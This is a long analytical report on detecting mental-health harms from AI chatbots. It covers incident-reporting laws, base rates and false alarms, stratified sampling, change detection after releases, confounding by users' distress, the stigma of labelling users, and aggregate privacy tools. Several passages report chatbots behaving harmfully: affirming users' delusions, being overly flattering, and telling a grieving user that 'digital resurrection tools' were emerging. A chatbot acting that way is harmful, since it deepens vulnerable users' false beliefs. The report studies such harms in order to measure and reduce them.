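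Makers of mental health software that counts as a medical device already have to report serious incidents, under requirements that Britain strengthened on 16 June 2025, according to MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025). Its examples include a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions, an AI assessment that leads to a wrong diagnosis, and a fault in virtual reality treatment that makes a patient's anxiety worse. It also cites a review in which only 26 per cent of trials of digital mental health products reported adverse events with their main results.

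Because these rules depend mainly on the purpose a maker claims, they leave out general chatbots. If a therapy app that counts as a device reinforces a patient's delusion and serious harm follows, its maker has to tell the regulator. The maker of a general chatbot that sends the same person the same words has no such duty, even though the chatbot may have a thousand times as many users. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the Yellow Card scheme to take reports of mental health harm from any AI system. A public form like this would not need the companies' cooperation.

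### Reporting duties in December 2026

| Rule | Who must report | What they report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| British medical device rules | Makers of devices, including some software | Serious incidents | Strengthened 16 June 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | Formally 2 August 2026, but in practice probably 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
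| California SB 53 | A few leading developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A few leading developers | Much the same as SB 53 | 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly number of crisis referrals, and safety procedures | 1 July 2027 |

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73* comes closest in its aims to the monitoring of medicines. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes creating an "early warning system" as one of the article's purposes. Article 73 has a start date of 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the rules determining which systems are high-risk. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used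 in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The amendment did not postpone Article 73, so the duty to report seems to have begun on schedule, before the rules that decide who must report. As of July, the Commission had not published its final guidance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The listed fields include employment, education, policing and access to essential services, so even in 2028 Article 73 may not cover a chatbot that people use mainly for company or advice.

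Article 55 matters more for general chatbots. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists serious harm to a person's health among the incidents companies must report. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must follow news reports and incident databases, let users and third parties report incidents, and notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

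That is fast enough to be useful, but Mengesha and colleagues identify several gaps. The authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. Article 55 also binds the model's provider, not companies that build on the model, so the operator of a companion app that rents its model would not have to report anything under it.

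California's SB 243 is aimed at companion apps. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the law's definition of a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, with several exemptions. A California Legislature analysis written before the bill passed contrasted such products with general models like ChatGPT and Gemini, so the law's scope is uncertain. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data online. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, each operator must report how many times it referred users to crisis services.

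The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm. Suppose two apps each have 2,000 users in crisis. One detects 90 per cent of them and reports 1,800 referrals, while the other detects 10 per cent and reports 200. The second app looks nine times as safe, but it is more dangerous because it misses 1,800 users in crisis. The figures also arrive late, because each report covers the previous calendar year. If operators report every July, a surge in January 2027 will become public in July 2028 or later.

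Mengesha and colleagues describe SB 53 and the RAISE Act as covering only catastrophic events and requiring no public disclosure. A single user's psychosis or suicide would fall far below that threshold. As of May 2026, they knew of no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York that required incident reports specifically about AI.

### A minimum for a company and for a public body

A large chatbot company needs at least three sources:

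- **Its own logs.** It should estimate every week how many users show signs of crisis, separately for each version of the product, and check a random sample of conversations for problems its software was not built to find.
- **A reporting form open to relatives and friends.** Someone with clinical training should read what they send, together with the emails that reach executives.
- **A consenting panel with a comparison group.** This would show what happens to people after they close the app. The company could pay for it, but an outside research team should run it and be free to publish the results.

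A public body can't see the logs, so it needs a different combination:

- **A national form modelled on the Yellow Card.** Anyone should be able to use it, for any chatbot, whatever purpose the maker claims.
- **A standing question in selected clinics and emergency departments.** A few dozen sites that ask every patient would be more informative than thousands that ask when they remember. They should include early-psychosis services, eating-disorder clinics and hospitals that treat the elderly.
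- **Regular figures from the companies.** The body needs the number of users by age group, how long they use the product, and the date of every significant change to it. If it has no power to demand these, it could survey the public about chatbot use each year, which would give it a rougher denominator several months late.

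## Telling a real signal from noise

Most of the distress in company logs, clinic records and reporting forms would exist without chatbots. To find the harm a product causes, an analyst first has to know how much distress to expect without it and how many recorded cases are mistakes. The analyst can then ask whether a rise is larger than chance would produce and whether the product caused it.

### Distress among users and harm from the product

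The main public figures are still those in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one category, so the figures can't be added together.

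OpenAI counted messages as well as users, and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in only 0.01 per cent of messages. If the users who show these signs write as much as everyone else, the signs appear in about one in seven of their messages, or one in 21 if they write three times as much. Someone who read only one message from such a user's week would therefore usually see nothing wrong.

These rates are far lower than general figures for mental illness, but they measure something narrower. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites an estimate that 23.4 per cent of US adults had a mental illness of any kind in the past year, whereas OpenAI looked for signs of an emergency within one week.

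A fairer comparison would use the same condition and the same period. US government surveys have found that roughly 1.5 per cent of adults make a suicide plan at some point in a year. At that rate, if each period of planning lasted four weeks, it would overlap about five calendar weeks, and 0.14 per cent of people would be affected in any given week. If it lasted one day, the figure would be 0.03 per cent. OpenAI's 0.15 per cent could therefore be about what we would expect without ChatGPT, or five times as much. The comparison also depends on how many people planning suicide would write about it to a chatbot, which nobody has measured.

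The psychosis figure is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 1 per cent of users had a psychotic disorder, as in the earlier invented example, and 7 per cent of them wrote something in a given week that revealed it. Those users would account for the whole 0.07 per cent even if ChatGPT had harmed none of them.

Even a perfect comparison with the general population would not measure harm. People in distress may seek out a chatbot, so its users could have a high rate of distress even if the chatbot didn't cause it. If ChatGPT became better at comforting people, more of them might come to it in a crisis, and the rate of distress among users would rise while the harm fell. The count also leaves out people harmed by a chatbot who never write about their symptoms, such as someone who has stopped seeing friends.

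To measure harm, an analyst needs the excess, which is the number of cases among users minus the number the same people would have had without the product. A serious excess could barely change the total. If ChatGPT had caused one in 100 of the 560,000 cases of possible psychosis or mania in one week, that would be 5,600 people, but without them the rate would fall only from 0.07 to 0.0693 per cent.

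OpenAI has since published new figures for use, but no new estimate of distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. At the old rate, 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the increase of 70,000 since October 2025 would come entirely from growth in the number of users. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said in October 2026 that fewer than 2 per cent of teenage users talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. That figure is useful for measuring exposure, but it doesn't show how those teenagers are doing.

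OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), and that report is the next opportunity for new estimates. OpenAI warned in 2025 that changes in its methods might make later estimates hard to compare with earlier ones, so new estimates will be much more useful if the company also applies its 2025 method to a sample of recent conversations.

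### False alarms and missed cases

Software that looks for a rare condition can miss real cases or flag people who don't have the condition. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition it doesn't flag. The table shows two hypothetical programs, each with a sensitivity of 90 per cent, checking 1,000,000 users, of whom 700 (0.07 per cent) have the condition.

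| Specificity | Real cases flagged | Other users flagged | Alarms that are right | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% | 1,629 |
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% | 10,623 |

Most of the alarms from both programs are wrong, even though the programs seem accurate, because users without the condition outnumber those with it by more than 1,400 to 1. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease and saying it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

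False alarms also hide changes in the number of real cases. If that number doubled to 1,400, alarms from the better program would rise by 39 per cent, and alarms from the worse one by only 6 per cent. If the better program's specificity fell from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent, its alarms would rise by more, 61 per cent, with no change in anyone's health. This might happen if writing horror stories with the chatbot became popular.

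If OpenAI's published rate of 0.07 per cent is the unadjusted share of users its software flagged, the software can't have wrongly flagged more than that, so its specificity must be at least 99.93 per cent. Even with specificity that high, most of the flagged users could have been well.

Reviewers can estimate how many alarms are false by reading a random sample. With the better program, 500 alarms a week would be enough to estimate the share of correct ones to within about four percentage points. At 800 million weekly users, the better program would produce 1.3 million alarms a week and the worse one 8.5 million. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. A company would have to deal with all the alarms to help each person, but a sample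 is enough to tell whether a harm is becoming more common.

Missed cases are much harder to count. The better program misses 70 people among the 998,000 it does not flag, so reviewers would have to check about 14,000 unflagged users to find one of them. It is more practical to test the software on cases whose answer is already known, such as conversations that patients have agreed to share or that testers have written.

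Testers have tried this with the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that explicit discussion of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating produced no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in a test of 450 prompts, and that OpenAI disputes the findings. Sensitivity can't be calculated from the second test's figures, because some of the prompts may not have called for an alert. OpenAI might also use a higher threshold for alerting a parent than for adding one to a weekly count. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the failures on a dozen accounts, because if the alerts caught half of such cases, they would miss twelve in a row only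 about once in 4,000 attempts.

All of these tests depend on somebody knowing the right answer. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They might agree more or less often about which users are ill, but a test can't show that software is more accurate than the judgements used to check it.

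### Sampling the at-risk group separately

Even with perfect detection, a change that affects few people is easy to miss in a sample of all users. In an invented example, 1 per cent of conversations involve users in acute distress. An update raises the rate of harm in those conversations from 2 to 3 per cent, while the rate in all other conversations stays at 0.01 per cent.

A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 30 harmful ones before the update and 40 after it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, almost a quarter of the time. A sample of 10,000 conversations from the distressed group would contain about 200 harmful ones before the update and 300 after it, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 such comparisons. To get equally strong evidence from random samples, the company would need about 1.4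 million conversations from each period.

Statisticians call this stratified sampling. They divide a population into groups, sample each one separately, and weight each result by the group's size to estimate the overall rate. Here the overall rate after the update is 1 per cent of 3 per cent plus 99 per cent of 0.01 per cent, or about 40 per 100,000.

A real company could not identify the distressed group perfectly. Suppose its software recognises 80 per cent of the group's conversations but also wrongly includes a small share of everyone else's. The last column of the table shows each rise divided by the usual chance variation, so a value of 3 or more is fairly convincing and a value below 2 is not.

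| Sample | Conversations really from the group | Harmful before | Harmful after | Rise compared with chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at random | 1% | 30 | 40 | 1.2 |
| 10,000, group identified perfectly | 100% | 200 | 300 | 4.5 |
| 10,000, with 1% of others wrongly included | 45% | 90 | 135 | 3.0 |
| 10,000, with 5% of others wrongly included | 14% | 29 | 43 | 1.7 |
| 10,000, with 10% of others wrongly included | 7% | 16 | 23 | 1.2 |

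Rough identification is therefore good enough, up to a point. Even the worst version in the table gives as much information as a random sample ten times its size. It also matters little how many of the group the software misses. If it recognised only 20 per cent of their conversations but wrongly included just 0.25 per cent of the others, 45 per cent of the sample would still be genuine and the evidence just as strong. But the people it misses may differ from those it finds, for instance because they hide their distress, and an update could affect them differently.

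A more dangerous error is for the software's mistakes to change at the same time as the product. Suppose the update in the third row also makes the chatbot's style more emotional, and the software starts wrongly including 2 per cent of the other conversations instead of 1 per cent. The sample would then contain about 87 harmful conversations after the update, compared with 90 before it. The company would see a slight improvement even though harm in the distressed group had risen by half. It can avoid this by using conversations from before the update to decide who belongs to the group.

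Several conversations from one person also carry less information than the same number from different people. If the 10,000 conversations came from 500 users with 20 each, and harm tended to recur in the same users (with a correlation of 0.2 between one user's conversations), chance variation would more than double and the convincing 4.5 in the second row would fall to 2.1. Sampling one conversation per user avoids this problem.

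The company should keep sampling everyone else too. If harm in the other conversations rose from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent, that would add ten harmful conversations per 100,000, as many as the rise in the distressed group, and a sample of only the distressed group would miss it. The overall rate can also mislead by falling while the distressed group's rate rises. If harm in the other conversations fell to almost zero while the distressed group's rate rose from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the overall rate would fall from 30 to 25 per 100,000.

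Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the rate of bad replies about self-harm fell, but that rate is also an average over all such conversations, so things could have gotten worse for a minority.

### Reports without a denominator

Public bodies and outside researchers usually have reports rather than samples. As with the incident databases, a rise in reports can come from more users, more harm or a larger share of harm being reported, and the reports alone can't show which.

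Company figures can also lack a baseline, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Without one, OpenAI's number could reflect more threats, more users, better detection or a lower threshold for referring cases to police.

Drug regulators compensate for the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. Their proportional reporting ratio is the share of a product's reports that concern a particular harm, divided by the same share for all other products. A common rule is to look more closely when there are at least three such reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test suggests the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The table applies the method to invented reports about chatbots.

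| Reports | Delusions | Other harms | Total | Share about delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other chatbots | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Chatbot A, before news coverage | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5.0% |
| Chatbot A, after news coverage | 40 | 190 | 230 | 17.4% |

Before the coverage, the ratio is 5.0 divided by 5.0, or 1, so chatbot A does not stand out. A newspaper then runs a story about a man who became deluded while using it, and 30 families who read the story report similar cases from the previous year. The ratio rises to 17.4 divided by 5.0, or about 3.5, although chatbot A has become no more dangerous. The difference comes from who reports, and a statistical test would not expose the mistake because the difference is real and far too large to be chance.

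Media coverage can also hide a signal. Suppose 20 of the 200 reports about chatbot A were about delusions, giving a ratio of 2. If a documentary about emotional dependence on chatbot A then prompted 200 people to report that problem, delusions would account for 20 of 400 reports, and the ratio would fall to 1.

One advantage of the ratio is that growth in use largely cancels out. If chatbot A's audience doubled and every kind of report doubled with it, the ratio would stay the same. But for the same reason, a chatbot that caused every kind of harm at ten times the usual rate would still have a ratio of 1. The method can show that a product's harms have an unusual pattern, but not that the product is unusually safe or dangerous.

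These errors would be easier to detect if the reporting form included questions about when the trouble began and what prompted the report. An analyst could then see that the 30 new reports describe old cases, and could calculate the ratio without people who mention a news story. The analyst can also look at harms the newspapers have not mentioned. If chatbot A's share of reports about disturbed sleep had started rising before the story appeared, publicity about delusions could hardly explain the rise.

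### Watching for change after a release

A company that checks its figures every week will eventually see an alarming rise even if nothing has changed. If each weekly check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93 per cent. If the company tracks 20 harms this way, it should expect about 52 false alarms a year, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

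Setting a much higher threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms, but a small, lasting increase can then go unnoticed for months. The cumulative sum chart, which factories have long used to detect faults, deals with this by adding up small excesses over time. Each week, the analyst takes the number of cases, subtracts the expected number and a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. An alarm goes off when the total passes a fixed limit.

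For the distressed group in the earlier example, the expected number is 200 harmful conversations in a weekly sample of 10,000, and the usual chance variation is 14. Common settings would be an allowance of 7 and a limit of 70. The weekly counts below are invented.

| Week after release | Harmful conversations | Excess over 207 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 221 | 14 | 14 |
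| 3 | 214 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 230 | 23 | 44 |
| 5 | 219 | 12 | 56 |
| 6 | 226 | 19 | 75 |

The running total passes 70 in week 6, although no single week looks alarming. With these settings, false alarms would occur about once in 18 years for one harm, or about once a year for 20 harms. If the true number rose from 200 to 214, the chart would take about ten weeks on average to detect it. A rule that required a single week above 242, which is 200 plus three times the usual variation, would take about 44 weeks. If the number jumped to 300, either method would almost certainly detect it in the first week.

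Newer methods reduce human review. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes one that combines many automatically generated labels with a small number of true ones and guarantees a limit on false alarms. The paper notes that such methods detect when risk has passed a threshold but don't identify its source. Comparing whole years, as Mengesha and colleagues do, can't replace frequent checks. They acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike that reverses within a period, and OpenAI's most flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days.

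The timing of an alarm depends mostly on how common harm is in a group, so an earlier alarm among at-risk users doesn't show that they were harmed earlier. Suppose an update raises everyone's rate of harm by half on the same day, from 2 to 3 per cent in the distressed group and from 0.01 to 0.015 per cent among everyone else. With samples of 10,000 conversations a week from each group, researchers would detect the first change within a week. To detect the second reliably, they would need about 900,000 conversations from before the update and as many from after it, or 90 weeks of sampling on each side. The alarm would come almost two years earlier in the distressed group, even though harm rose in both groups on the same day. That lead time is useful for early warning, but researchers who want to know whether vulnerable users are harmed earlier must compare the dates when harm began.

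#### Comparison groups

A trial that gives the new version to randomly selected users can separate the version's effect from the effects of other events that month. Here are invented results for users in the distressed group and for everyone else.

| Users | Harm before release | Harm after release | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed group, new version | 2.0% | 3.0% | +1.0 |
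| Distressed group, old version | 2.0% | 2.4% | +0.4 |
| Everyone else, new version | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 |

Harm also rose by 0.4 percentage points among distressed users who kept the old version, perhaps because of exams or bad news, so the new version's effect is about 0.6 points. A before-and-after comparison would have put it at 1.0. Comparing distressed users with everyone else would not have corrected this error, because exams and bad news may affect distressed users more. With 10,000 users on each version, a 0.6-point effect would mean 300 cases instead of 240, a difference 2.6 times the usual chance variation.

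If users can choose between versions, and the most distressed people dislike the new one and switch back, the new version will look safer than it is. The company should therefore count every user under the version it originally assigned, even if they switched. It should also keep some users on the old version for months, because some of these harms develop over weeks of conversation.

Scores from pre-release tests can't replace this comparison. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 per cent for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 92 per cent for the October version, so failures fell by almost 90 per cent. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated that they fell by 65 per cent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A test made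 from a model's known failures will give that model a low score, so any replacement with different weaknesses is likely to look better. Both estimates of the fall also count replies, so they don't measure how many people were better off.

### When distress drives use

Heavy use can be a symptom of distress, so it can be very strongly associated with crises even if the chatbot does no harm. In an invented example, 10,000 of 1,000,000 users are in crisis for reasons unrelated to AI. Of these, 30 per cent use the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch because they are awake at night and want someone to talk to. Among the other users, 2 per cent use it for that long, which is at the top of the range Geo News reports for teenagers.

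There would then be 22,800 heavy users, including 3,000 in crisis, a rate of 13.2 per cent compared with 0.7 per cent among everyone else. Heavy users would be 18 times as likely to be in crisis, but taking the chatbot away would not prevent any cases.

News reports often overlook the possibility that distress leads people to use chatbots more. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) describes a paper that linked extensive chatbot use to outcomes such as addiction-like attachment and self-harm. According to the headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" the harm. The paper drew on existing research, and if that research mainly found that distressed people use chatbots a lot, reviewing more of it would not strengthen the causal claim.

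An increase in use before a diagnosis is weak evidence that the use caused the illness, unless somebody also knows when the first symptoms appeared. For example, a user's logged hours may double two weeks before a psychiatrist diagnoses psychosis. But psychosis usually begins before the diagnosis, and the hours may have risen because the user was already losing sleep as a first symptom.

A better approach is to find differences in use that users' distress did not cause. Randomly assigning users to the old or new version of a chatbot does this, because people in crisis are equally likely to get either one. It can show whether the new version is worse than the old one, but not whether both are harmful compared with no chatbot.

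Reminders to take a break could help separate the effects of heavy use from distress that users already had. OpenAI added them to long sessions months after its safety researchers had suggested them. If it had first given them to a random half of heavy users, it could have tested the researchers' concern about heavy use and the remedy together. In a hypothetical trial, 100,000 heavy users get reminders and 100,000 do not. The reminders cut average use by half an hour a day, and 1,800 people in the first group have a crisis, compared with 2,000 in the second. That difference would be more than three times the usual chance variation, and because of the random assignment, the users' existing distress could not explain it. It would not prove that spending less time reduced the number of crises, since a reminder might also prompt someone to go to bed or call a friend.

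Where no experiment is possible, researchers can compare each person with themselves, for example by checking whether a user spent more hours with a chatbot in the week before a crisis than in ordinary weeks. This removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as a diagnosis or a lonely job, but not of things that change, such as a bereavement. To test for those, researchers could also track an activity that is unlikely to cause delusions, such as watching films. If film-watching rose before the crisis as much as chatbot use did, something else, such as insomnia, probably caused both increases.

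Transcripts can also help show whether a chatbot contributed to a delusion. If a user arrived with a complete theory about being followed, the chatbot did not invent it, though it may have strengthened it. If the chatbot first suggested that the user had been chosen for a mission, and the user adopted the idea over the next few days, the case for the chatbot's involvement is much stronger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company's software can now recognise some patterns that only emerge across separate conversations. But the company built it to detect suicide, self-harm and danger to others, not to trace where a belief came from. A transcript can't show whether the same person would have become ill over something else.

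For that reason, even a good experiment measures effects only on groups. In the comparison of versions, 300 of 10,000 distressed users came to harm on the new version and 240 would have on the old one, so the change caused roughly one case in five. That would be a strong reason to investigate the new version, but it would not show which 60 of the 300 people would otherwise have stayed well.

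## Monitoring at-risk groups without labelling individuals

A company can withdraw an update without knowing which users it harmed. But detecting the harm may require sorting conversations by signs of distress, and the results can easily end up attached to people's accounts.

### What stigma would consist of

Software could label someone as ill based on a guess. In the earlier example, a program with 99.9 per cent specificity flagged 1,629 users, 999 of whom did not have the condition. If the company stored those flags, most of the people it had recorded as possibly psychotic would be well, and they would probably never learn of the record.

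A company that labels individual users as at risk might then treat them differently. Karthik Sarma told UCSF (2026) that companies might use markers from patients' chat logs to restrict access to chatbots or, for children, to alert parents. Either step could protect someone in a crisis, but after a false alarm it could cut a person off from a tool they need for work or expose a private conversation.

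A label also makes it easier to blame the user. If a chatbot tells a sleepless man that he has uncovered a conspiracy, recording him as a "psychotic user" leaves out the chatbot's part in what happened. People who fear being watched may also stop telling anyone, even a doctor, about their symptoms.

### Evidence on labels and surveillance

Most of the evidence on labelling comes from outside AI. *The stigma of mental illness* (Angermeyer and Matschinger, 2003) reports a survey of about 5,000 people in Germany, who heard a description of someone with symptoms of either schizophrenia or depression. Those who identified the schizophrenia symptoms as a mental illness had more negative attitudes to the person, partly because they thought the person was dangerous. Identifying the depression as a mental illness made almost no difference to attitudes. A flag for possible psychosis is therefore likely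 to do more damage than a flag for low mood.

Clement and colleagues (2015) combined 144 studies in *What is the impact of mental health-related stigma on help-seeking?* and found a small to moderate link between stigma and not seeking help. The stigma-related barrier people reported most often was worry about others finding out.

Monitoring identifiable people can also make the data less accurate, because they may underreport their problems. *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner et al., 2011) compared the army's routine screening of soldiers back from Iraq with an anonymous survey in the same brigade. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in the anonymous survey.

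The study most similar to chatbot use is *It's only a computer* (Lucas and colleagues, 2014), in which 239 people talked to an on-screen virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things and showed sadness more openly than those who believed a person did. Some chatbot users may confide for the same reason and might stop if they learned that staff could read flagged conversations.

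There is no comparable evidence on whether chatbot users stop writing about a crisis when they know they are monitored, and a company would need it to interpret its own figures. Suppose 1,000 users in crisis write about it each week and the software recognises 90 per cent of them. If half of the 1,000 stop writing about it after the company announces the monitoring, the weekly count will fall from 900 to 450, even though just as many users are in crisis. The company could measure this effect by announcing the monitoring in some countries a month before others.

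So far, the evidence about the phrase "AI psychosis" is only argument. Au Yeung and colleagues object that the phrase stigmatises people. They also describe "looping effects", in which a category changes how people understand themselves and behave, which in turn changes the category. Someone who has read about AI psychosis may describe an ordinary manic episode in those terms, which would increase the number of apparent cases.

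But they also see benefits in a recognised name. It could validate patients' experiences, prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and help persuade insurers that the problem is real. An experiment could test these effects by giving people the same case history with different names for the problem, then asking how dangerous the patient seemed, who was at fault, and whether they would seek help in the patient's place.

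More precise descriptions might avoid some of the harm. Harvard (2026) describes a typology by John Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux that sorts cases by the AI's role in the delusion: catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. The categories describe what the chatbot did or what the delusion was about, not a kind of person. Assigning a case to one of the first three still requires a judgement about cause that the evidence often can't support.

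### Layers instead of labels

In the University of Edinburgh's *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), the bioethicist Florencia Luna recalls that critics thought the concept of vulnerability was vague and prone to stereotyping. She blamed the habit of applying it as a label, as in "pregnant women are vulnerable", and proposed the metaphor of layers instead. A person can have several layers at once, and each layer depends on circumstances, so it can disappear when those circumstances change.

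Luna (2019), in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, turns the metaphor into a method for finding the layers and judging which matter most. *Vulnerability in practice* applies two more of her ideas: that outside conditions can trigger a vulnerability that would otherwise do no harm, and that some layers have cascading effects, creating or worsening others.

Ms. A, who came to believe her dead brother had left an AI version of himself, had at least three layers of vulnerability: lost sleep, a stimulant and grief. Losing sleep may have given her more hours with the chatbot, which kept her awake. The chatbot's replies were a possible trigger. According to UCSF, it warned her that a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible, but after she urged it to use "magical realism energy", it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging in real life.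 The company would have learned none of this from the label "psychiatric patient", which would have stayed on her record even after she had slept.

For measurement, this means recording situations and patterns of conversation instead of diagnoses. Sharma and colleagues did something similar by rating vulnerability separately for each conversation, as an "amplifying factor" that may make harm more likely. The table lists possible substitutions.

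| Instead of recording | Record |
|---|---|
| Psychotic user | The user became more certain of an unusual belief, and the chatbot agreed with it |
| Manic user | Long sessions after 3 a.m. on four nights in a week |
| Lonely user | The user said the chatbot was the only one they could talk to |
| Dependent user | The user asked permission for everyday decisions, and the chatbot gave it |
| Obsessive user | The user asked for the same reassurance ten times, and the chatbot gave it each time |

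These records also cover people who have never seen a psychiatrist. Three of the five include the chatbot's behaviour, which the company can change. Hospitals count diagnoses, though, so the company's figures would be harder to compare with theirs. The new wording also doesn't protect users if the company keeps these records by name for years, because anyone who reads "long sessions after 3 a.m." every week can guess at an illness.

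### How Clio works

The alternative to keeping records about people is to keep only totals. Anthropic's system for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe and which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
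2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups conversations with similar answers.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description for it.
5. A model audits each description and removes any that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation.

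In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 per cent contained private information, compared with about 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. A model also made these judgements, though it had been right on 98 per cent of 1,237 separate test cases.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used artificial medical conversations to show that protections of this kind can still leak details of a person's health. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider a capable enough adversary. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which should improve privacy but will hide more of the rare events.

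Clio's privacy also depends on company policy. Tamkin and colleagues write that when Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, the company switches off the minimum sizes and the audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. A company that promised to monitor distress only in aggregate would therefore have to say who could lift the restrictions and why.

### What aggregation loses

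The most serious loss for early warning is the ability to see how a user changes over time. Each study draws its own random sample, so a user whose belief hardens over two weeks appears, if at all, as a few unconnected conversations. The system also puts each conversation in only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If someone asks for help with a job application and mentions in passing that they haven't slept for three days, the summary may include only the application.

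Mistakes are also hard to find when nobody can read the conversations. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use Clio to study about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the groups first tested their questions on a public set of chats they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the University of Oxford group's questions because it suspected that faulty wording had distorted them.

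Anthropic also warns in its appendix that the descriptions tend to "assume the worst", so they may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The accuracy tests covered conversation topics, and nobody validated judgements of users' emotional states in the same way. Clio's descriptions can therefore suggest what to investigate, but to measure how common distress is, a company should ask a fixed question with a "none" option and check the answers against conversations that people have agreed to share.

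### How privacy can hide a rare harm

Suppose a new harm affects one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that is 10,000 harmful conversations. A random sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 of them, so a system with a minimum group size of 50 would discard the group or merge it with another. If the harm became twice as common, the expected number would be 50, and the group would still fall short of the minimum about half the time. A rule that required 50 separate accounts would hide even more, because a few people in crisis can produce many conversations.

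Adding noise is the other common method. Differential privacy, its most rigorous form, guarantees that adding or removing any one conversation barely changes the chance of any particular result. A number called epsilon limits this change. At an epsilon of 0.1, the chance of a result can rise by no more than about 10.5 per cent of its original value. For a simple count, the system achieves this by adding a random number, typically around 14 in either direction.

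The table shows the effect on the invented harm. It also includes a sample drawn only from conversations that show distress, assuming these make up 1 per cent of the total and contain all the harm. As before, a rise at least 3 times as large as the chance variation is fairly convincing.

| Sample of 250,000 | Harmful before | Harmful after | Rise compared with chance variation | The same, with noise added |
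|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 25 | 50 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Conversations showing distress | 2,500 | 5,000 | 28.9 | 28.1 |

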